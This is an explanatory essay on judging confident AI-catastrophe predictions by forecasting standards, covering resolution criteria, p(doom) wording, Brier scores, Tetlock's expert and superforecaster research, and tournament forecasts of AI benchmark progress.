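# How to weigh confident AI risk claims from commentators without track records

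## What an unscored AI risk claim is and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are now a regular part of public debate. The forecasters include computer scientists, company founders, investors, journalists, consultants and professional futurists. The predicted outcomes range from mass loss of life to human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over machines. Many forecasters give a probability, which they call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term started as an online in-joke and reached the news in 2023. The estimates vary widely. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay that opposes assigning such probabilities, lists 95–100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk; 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; and 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen.

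People deciding which commentators to believe would normally check their track records. A track record is all of a person's or organization's past forecasts, compared with what happened. Most public commentators on AI catastrophe do not have one. Their predictions are unscored claims, meaning that nobody has checked them against an outcome, because the wording is too vague, the date has not come, or nobody has tried.

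### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

Here are three invented claims like those in interviews and opinion columns, with what each would need before it could be scored.

| Claim | Defined event? | Date? | Probability? | Judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By the end of 2030, AI will have caused a catastrophe." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "AI is slipping out of our control, faster than most people realise." | No | No | No | No |
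| "There's a 90% chance of doom." | No | No | Yes | No |

Even the first claim, which looks the most testable, can't be scored. Suppose that in 2029 a hospital network that runs on AI software goes down and forty people die. The forecaster could count that as a hit, a critic could call it an ordinary computer failure, and both readings would fit the wording. The claim lacks resolution criteria, a written rule for what will count as the prediction coming true, by when, and who decides. The same problem arises with less dramatic subjects. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses the question of whether the robotaxi firm Waymo will "expand to London". A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expanding, and they may come months apart.

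Even dramatic AI predictions can be too ambiguous to score. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous blogger Jotto999 (2022) reports hearing several times that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is an exception because everyone would notice it. Jotto999 disagrees, citing the AGI question on Metaculus, a website where people post numerical forecasts. That question was worded far more carefully than most commentators' predictions, yet it still had ambiguities that could have prevented anyone from settling it.

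The second claim has no number either, and words are a poor substitute because people interpret them so differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop run by the forecasting company Good Judgment, where participants converted the phrase "fair chance" into percentages ranging from 15% to 75%. The phrase comes from advice given before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a chart tying such phrases to numbers, but it was not adopted at the time, according to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding the numbers into verbal-style categories made them less accurate. This is evidence against the usual defence of vague wording, that a number would only add arbitrary detail.

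"There's a 90% chance of doom" gives a number without defining the event. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several possible meanings: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after AGI arrives, if it arrives. A person could consistently answer 5% to the first and 90% to the last. People also disagree about whether doom requires anyone to die. In a tiny online poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count human disempowerment as doom, whereas the best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question.

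That survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), led by Katja Grace, also shows how much wording can affect the answers. When Grace's team asked how likely future AI advances were to cause such an outcome, the median answer was 5%. A separate group was asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control AI systems, and their median was 10%. But losing control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the second probability ought to be no higher than the first. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the first wording left the median at 5%. If AI researchers answering a written questionnaire are this sensitive to phrasing, a figure given in an interview, without a specific question, is very hard to interpret.

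### Four reasons a claim goes unscored

Vagueness is the most common reason a claim can't be scored, and the passage of time doesn't fix it. Jotto999 imagines a financial pundit who keeps repeating that something bad is brewing in the markets, adds that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit after every sell-off. Nothing that happens could prove this pundit wrong. Such a claim can be scored only if the person who made it commits to something more specific.

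Other claims are clear but can't be scored yet, such as a well-specified forecast about 2045. Most serious predictions about AGI are of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, points out that forecasters can't be judged on their AGI forecasts because none have resolved. It also cautions that good results on short-term questions may not carry over, since a forecaster can be reliable about next year's test scores and unreliable about distant, vaguely defined events. Long-range claims can eventually be scored, but perhaps too late to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) observes that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and "by then we may have dallied too long."

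Other claims are unscored only because nobody has checked them, although the date has passed and the facts are public. Scoring a commentator who makes such claims would take about a week's work. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, checks the past predictions of Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic. Luu had earlier done the same for well-known futurists.

The last kind applies only to extinction, and neither careful wording nor waiting can fix it. Suppose the claim "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2035" has flawless resolution criteria. People alive in 2036 could mark it wrong, but nobody would be left to mark it right. The opposite claim, "AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2035", can therefore be marked right but never wrong. In any record that survivors compile on this question, the people who said not to worry will look right, whether the true risk was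 one in a million or one in three.

Forecasters also have an incentive to understate the risk of an event that would prevent them from being paid. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and is due to be paid at the quarter's end. The adviser gets nothing if the firm fails, so reporting a risk of zero is the best strategy whatever the true risk. Lehmann puts global catastrophe in the same class. Betting markets have a similar problem. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that someone who bets on an existential disaster makes money only if it happens.

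Some AI risk claims could still be scored if they came true. For example, people would be alive to check a prediction that AI will contribute to an attack killing ten thousand people. Many extinction claims are too vague to score, regardless of whether anyone would be left to score them.

### How scoring works

Forecasts that do resolve are usually measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means the forecaster was completely certain and wrong every time.

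Suppose three forecasters predict the same ten events, and seven of the events happen. The first gave every event a 95% chance, the second gave each 70%, and the third, who knew nothing, gave each 50%.

| Stated probability | Seven hits | Three misses | Total ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175 | 3 × 0.95² = 2.7075 | 0.2725 |
| 70% | 7 × 0.30² = 0.63 | 3 × 0.70² = 1.47 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 7 × 0.50² = 1.75 | 3 × 0.50² = 0.75 | 0.25 |

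The confident forecaster scores worse than the coin, despite being right seven times out of ten and probably coming across as the best informed of the three. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the three misses, because squaring weights confident errors very heavily.

A little algebra shows where the line falls. If someone states the probability *p* every time and the events happen a fraction *q* of the time, the score is

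*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating a probability that differs from the real frequency. The second does not depend on what the forecaster said. With *q* at 0.7, the score is 0.21 plus the square of the gap between *p* and 0.7, so anyone who says more than 90% scores worse than a coin flip's 50%. A forecaster does best by honestly saying 70%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule.

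That property was the reason for inventing the score. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could game the existing marking schemes by hedging. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to state anything but their real opinion. A forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them, he wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so figures on his original scale are twice the modern ones.)

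The gap between *p* and *q* reflects calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier published a calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Calibration alone is not enough for a good score. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The Bureau's forecasts for those ten occasions scored better, at about 0.095, because the forecasters could partly tell the wet occasions from the dry ones.

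That flat 30% is a base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. It is a sensible starting point for anyone without special knowledge, and a forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing. For AI catastrophe, it is hard to decide which events count as the same kind. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* notes that human extinction has a base rate of zero, but concedes that this is only mild comfort. Any species able to calculate its own extinction rate would get zero, because it has not gone extinct. Other comparisons, such as new technologies that went badly wrong or species that met a more capable competitor, give very different base rates. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that there is no principled way to choose among them. That seems too strong, since some comparisons are plainly closer than others, but the range of possible comparisons does mean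 that a base rate of zero cannot settle the dispute by itself.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts asking in mid-October whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with asking whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030. Someone who answers only easy questions like the first will have a good Brier score. A proper comparison of two forecasters requires that they answer the same questions or that their scores be adjusted for difficulty.

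### Remembered hits and missing records

People rarely see a complete list of a commentator's forecasts. They hear about the one that came true, often from the commentator. Suppose a thousand pundits each predict a different surprising event, and each event has a 2% chance of happening. About twenty of them will be right by luck and can cite their predictions for the rest of their careers, while the other 980 won't mention theirs.

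A single forecast that appears to fail is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The Wharton article describes a journalist who declared a forecast wrong after a court upheld a law that the forecast had given a 25% chance of surviving, but things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Ten forecasts are enough to detect gross overconfidence. If someone's 95% predictions came true 95% of the time, and the events were independent, seven or fewer out of ten would come true in only about 1% of cases. But ten forecasts can hardly separate a forecaster whose predictions come true 70% of the time from one who manages 60%. The first will get exactly seven right 27% of the time, and the second 21%.

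Rereading old arguments to see who was right is no substitute for scoring forecasts. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Zack Davis recalled Hanson's view that AI would learn to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Large language models have made that view look badly wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky had come off better on several points, but added that the debate had been about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and that AI development had since become a business of billion-dollar projects. Both men cited things the debaters had really said, but Davis himself warned that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record.

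Most commentators have no forecasting record, which is different from having a bad one. A bad record is evidence against a forecaster because their predictions resolved, somebody counted them all, and the score was poor. A missing record is not evidence of poor judgement, but it leaves the listener without one of the usual reasons for trust, so the argument has to rely on other support. Collecting only hits or only misses cannot establish whether a commentator's record is good or bad. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's past predictions, acknowledged that how he found his examples affected how representative they were.

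The same applies to reassurance. "AI poses no danger" has no defined event, date or judge, and read literally it is a forecast of 0%, which is as confident as a forecast can be. It is a prediction about how a new technology will behave over an unlimited future, though it can sound like a refusal to predict. Each year without an AI disaster will seem to confirm it, but someone who put the annual risk at 2% would also expect 98 out of 100 years to pass without one.

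## How accurate pundits, experts and superforecasters have been in world affairs

Few AI commentators have a track record, but researchers have scored forecasts about world affairs from several hundred political experts and thousands of volunteers. Much of this work goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years asking specialists for probabilities about politics and economics and comparing their answers with what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017).

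### Tetlock's 284 experts

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a detailed summary of the book by the blogger Jason Collins, reports that the 284 participants typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining strength at the next election. Another asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes, so six points meant a 60% chance. Most outcomes were known within one, three or five years.

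Accounts of Tetlock's book disagree about how many forecasts it covers. Many give 82,361, but Tetlock later wrote of about 29,000 predictions in a 2014 article with Barbara Mellers and others. The figures probably differ because some accounts count each probability separately, and experts gave three per question, one for each possible outcome. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, so the larger figure would count probabilities and the smaller one answers to questions. If so, treating the 82,361 as separate predictions overstates the evidence, because any two of the probabilities for a question determine the third.

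The best-known result is that the experts barely beat a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces the book's scores, where higher is better and the experts' average is zero.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several variables | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
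| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.025 |
| Experts | 0.00 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | −0.01 |
| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. Extrapolating the latest trend also beat the experts. But another simple rule, predicting from recent base rates, did worse than assigning every outcome an equal chance.

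In Tetlock's study, knowledge helped up to a point, but deep specialization added little beyond it. Experts struggled to beat people from outside their specialty, but those outsiders were experts in other fields. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, whose performance Collins describes as "truly woeful". The common conclusion that expertise is worthless therefore goes too far. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use his book as a reason for ignoring experts on Brexit.

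The economist Bryan Caplan made a related objection in a post for Econlib (2005). Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider dumb, and Caplan argued that this removed the matters on which a field has reached a solid consensus, so the study tested experts only on controversial questions. The objection is fair, but it gives little reason to trust experts' forecasts about AI catastrophe, which is a highly controversial subject. It does mean that an AI researcher's likely inaccuracy as a forecaster is no reason to doubt their account of how current systems work.

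The experts also had little reason to try hard. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that the study had no public winners or losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. Collins suspects that the experts gave many of their answers without much thought.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

Tetlock looked for what set the better experts apart. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference, but style of thinking did. He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels for two styles. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine evidence that points in different directions. On the scale above, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs scored −0.025, which is below the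 chimpanzee's score.

Part of the difference came from how experts reacted to surprises. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their view after an unexpected result, based on the odds they had given beforehand. Foxes made about 59% of that shift and hedgehogs 19%. Hedgehogs also did worse inside their own specialty than outside it. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Tetlock said the experts most likely to "go off the cliff" had very strong opinions, prized simplicity and were making longer-term predictions. Extra knowledge made them worse, because they used it selectively to justify more extreme forecasts.

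That description fits some people who are certain AI will kill everyone and some who are certain it is a bubble. This is a modest reason to be cautious about both groups. Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire, and a listener who labels someone a hedgehog after one podcast is guessing. Someone who sounds sure of a conclusion may also have reached it from many kinds of evidence.

One of the hedgehogs' excuses, familiar from arguments about risk, was that they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, and the hedgehogs still scored worse. It may be sensible to prepare for a danger that has a 5% chance of happening, but it is still inaccurate to put the chance at 60%.

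The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was nearly as accurate as the average of the foxes, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. Errors cancel only if they differ, so averaging ten commentators who all hold the same theory would leave the theory's mistakes in place.

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the likelihood of detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the possibilities into stories involving election results, a Quebec referendum, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities for those stories added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. Each story alone apparently seemed plausible enough for the experts to give it a substantial probability. Readers of vivid, branching accounts of how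 AI might go wrong could easily make the same mistake.

The book's evidence that famous pundits are the worst forecasters is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Better-known experts did worse, but Overcoming Bias calls the correlation "mild" and lists it among background factors, none of which reached statistical significance. The book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, makes a somewhat different claim, that the qualities that go with good judgement are the opposite of those the media prize in pundits. That claim is about style, and the fox and hedgehog results support it fairly well. Fame is a poor proxy for style, since people become famous for many reasons, including scientific work done long before they made any forecasts. A weak correlation among 284 political experts in the late twentieth century gives little reason to trust a particular AI researcher less for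 appearing on television.

### American pundits in the 2008 election

Unlike Tetlock, whose experts answered his questions in private, five students at Hamilton College in New York State scored predictions that pundits had chosen to make in public (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, 2011). They started with 56 widely read columnists and frequent guests on Sunday political programmes, drew names at random, and searched each person's columns and appearances from September 2007 to December 2008 for predictions. If someone had made fewer than five testable predictions, they drew another name, so the vaguest pundits were never scored. The final sample was 26 people.

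A correct prediction earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and a hedge earned nothing. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores ran from −10 to 10. The table shows four of the results.

| Pundit | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Hit rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman, economist and columnist | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 8.2 |
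| Kathleen Parker, columnist | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 6.7 |
| Nancy Pelosi, Democratic politician | 27 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 74% | 6.3 |
| Newt Gingrich, Republican politician | 23 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 57% | 3.5 |

Hamilton College reported that only nine of the 26 pundits did better than a coin toss, but many of the other 17 may have made too few predictions to pass the test. For example, a pundit who is right 70% of the time and makes 15 testable predictions would need at least 12 correct to be distinguishable from a coin at the usual 5% level, and would manage that only about 30% of the time.

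The successes deserve some suspicion too. Beating a coin flip is easy when a prediction is nearly certain to come true, and the students admitted that many were. For example, the columnist Maureen Dowd got credit for saying that the United States would have a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time. Politicians also tended to predict that their own side would win, and 2008 was a very good year for Democrats. Pelosi might have scored much lower in a good year for Republicans. There is also reason to doubt the students' coding. According to their write-up, Parker predicted that the Republican ticket of John McCain and Sarah Palin would win, yet they recorded none of her predictions as wrong.

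The students also made a small statistical error. They calculated the chance of guessing exactly as many predictions right as each pundit did, when they should have calculated the chance of guessing at least that many right. They described their method as more conservative, but it makes the results look more significant. Correcting the error barely changes Krugman's figure, which rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012. It matters more for borderline cases such as the columnist David Brooks, whose figure rises from 0.052 to 0.084.

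The study is still useful because it shows that five undergraduates could build partial track records for public figures from published material. It is a limited measure of how accurate pundits are in general, since it covers one country and one election, and most of the published profiles contain about six to thirty predictions.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock later studied how good forecasting could get under better conditions. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament among five research teams. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013 (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Over the four years, forecasters made more than a million forecasts on more than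 500 events, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019).

Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Over the first two years, its best method gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%.

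The project also randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so it could test why some forecasts were better. In their 2014 article, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute gains of roughly 10% each to three things:

- recruiting and keeping better forecasters;
- a short training course, which taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence;
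- having people work in teams or trade in a prediction market, where they buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens.

Better ways of combining the forecasts added about 35%, more than all three of those together. The project's statisticians gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, a step they call extremizing. Tetlock explained the reason to 80,000 Hours with an example in which a leader's advisers each put the chance of something at 70%. If they all read the same report, the combined answer is 70%. But if one has satellite images, another has a human source and another has broken a code, the combined answer should be higher, because each has evidence the others lack.

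If three advisers start from even odds and each arrives at a 70% chance using fully independent evidence, their combined forecast should be about 93%, because odds of 7 to 3 multiplied together three times give 343 to 27. Real forecasters share much of their information, so the correct adjustment is smaller, and the statisticians estimated it from past data. Similarly, agreement among AI experts is strong evidence if they reached their views separately, and much weaker evidence if they all read the same book.

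Superforecasters came out of the same project. Each year the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. These forecasters did not fall back towards the average as lucky gamblers do, although some experts the researchers consulted had expected them to. In the second year, five teams of twelve people each beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, gives the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next as 0.65, and says that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year.

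The correlation of 0.65 is good evidence of lasting skill, since luck alone would have produced one near zero. But some of the persistence may have come from the special treatment superforecasters received. They got able teammates and a flattering title when they were selected, and with a correlation of 0.65, people chosen for an outstanding year would normally do somewhat worse afterward. In 2014 the researchers were still planning experiments to measure how much ordinary forecasters would gain from the same treatment.

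### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

People often claim that the project's superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. The claim dates from November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported it on the word of a participant. Slate Star Codex repeated it as a victory over CIA analysts, and it has since become a standard argument for preferring skilled generalists to specialists.

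*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, reviews the evidence on how the two groups compare. People usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the forecasting tournament for IARPA, and colleagues. The study used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 to compare the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market open to people across the intelligence agencies. The project's method had about 35% less error, scoring 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, while the market scored 0.23.

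That margin doesn't establish the popular claim. The project's figure drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, and Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. When the volunteers traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts' market, and their plain average did notably worse than the analysts. The advantage appeared when statisticians weighted the volunteers' forecasts and extremized them (pushed them closer to 0% or 100%), which nobody did for the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein's team also picked the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

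It is unclear how much the analysts' market tested expertise. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's post, Christian Ruhl pointed out that analysts chose which questions to answer. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might therefore have been guessing the price of the rouble.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, a director and a senior vice president at Good Judgment, conceded in reply that they had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Their indirect evidence was that, in the tournament's fourth year, a market made up of superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts the year before. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would also have beaten the analysts' market, though the comparison spans two years and two sets of questions. They also noted that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had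 closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so the column's 30% figure may have come from other data.

The accuracy of the analysts' market is an imperfect guide to the accuracy of their ordinary reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that the market was more accurate than 99 forecasts from 41 written intelligence reports. But the reports gave their forecasts in words, which five other analysts had to translate into numbers. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of these translations and the accuracy of the translators' own forecasts on the same questions, so the 2018 study may have measured the translators' accuracy as much as the reports'.

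Leech and Yagudin are confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models, but much less sure that they beat experts. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In the only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which is unpublished, the forecasters did about 3% better. A good forecasting record is therefore a reason to trust someone over a pundit who has none, but a poor reason to dismiss a specialist, particularly in a technical field.

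### Short horizons and few rare events

The tournament results come from questions that had clear resolution criteria and mostly took between a month and a year to resolve. According to AI Impacts, the organizers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, which rules out most catastrophes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who had accused them of using tournaments to estimate extreme risks, that this "never was the goal". They had designed the programme to help intelligence analysts, so they asked questions that resolve quickly. Superforecasters were skilled at such questions but still badly underestimated AI progress.

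Adding rare events to a tournament would not solve the problem by itself, because the Brier score squares errors and so barely penalizes mistaking one small probability for another. A forecaster could finish near the top while badly misjudging the probability of every disaster in the tournament. Someone who says 60% when the true probability is 70% loses 0.01 per question on average. Someone who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% understates the danger tenfold but loses only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much.

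Long-range forecasts are even scarcer, but Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997. He asked some of his participants which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. So specialists can keep an advantage for decades on some subjects. The researchers stress that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the participants had little time to think.

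Long horizons also call for arithmetic that many people get wrong. If the chance of an event is *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 1% annual risk of nuclear war compounds to about 63% over a century. People who add up the annual risks get 100%, and people who reuse the annual figure get 1%. Two commentators can therefore agree on the annual risk and still give very different figures for the century.

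The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. When forecasts are about rare disasters, a single event can determine which forecasters look more accurate.

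## How well each group has forecast AI progress

Researchers have begun scoring forecasts about AI, though over a much shorter period than Tetlock's studies covered. Most of these forecasts concern AI companies' revenue or AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Nearly every group underestimated progress on both, and superforecasters were usually further off than AI experts.

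### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered subjects including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, the institute encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

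According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

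By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of the outcomes were achievements by AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had assigned to each one.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
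| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought the olympiad result was nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it very unlikely. If they had been answering a single yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

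If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. This figure comes from dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four ratios together. But the outcomes mostly had the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

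The experts were not more accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster technological change in general, and AI happened to progress quickly.

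Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule does well on such questions, but it would have predicted no progress on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

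Both groups still did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the difference between the middle of a class and the bottom 3%.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Because AGI is vaguely defined, one of them depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that it exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

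### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before most people had used a chatbot, which may partly explain why they missed the progress that followed. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025, when the pace of progress was much easier to see. *Introducing LEAP* describes monthly surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, planned to continue through 2028.

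The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Their professions made almost no difference to their forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are more sceptical than AI company employees, at least among people who agree to join such a panel.

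The experts' forecasts for one programming benchmark soon proved too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the jump in the best score implied.

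Something similar happened in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

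By the time of the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters had changed their minds more than experts had. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Assuming AGI arrives this century, they expected it in 2047, and the experts expected it in 2050. The assumption that superforecasters always expect slower progress than experts is therefore out of date.

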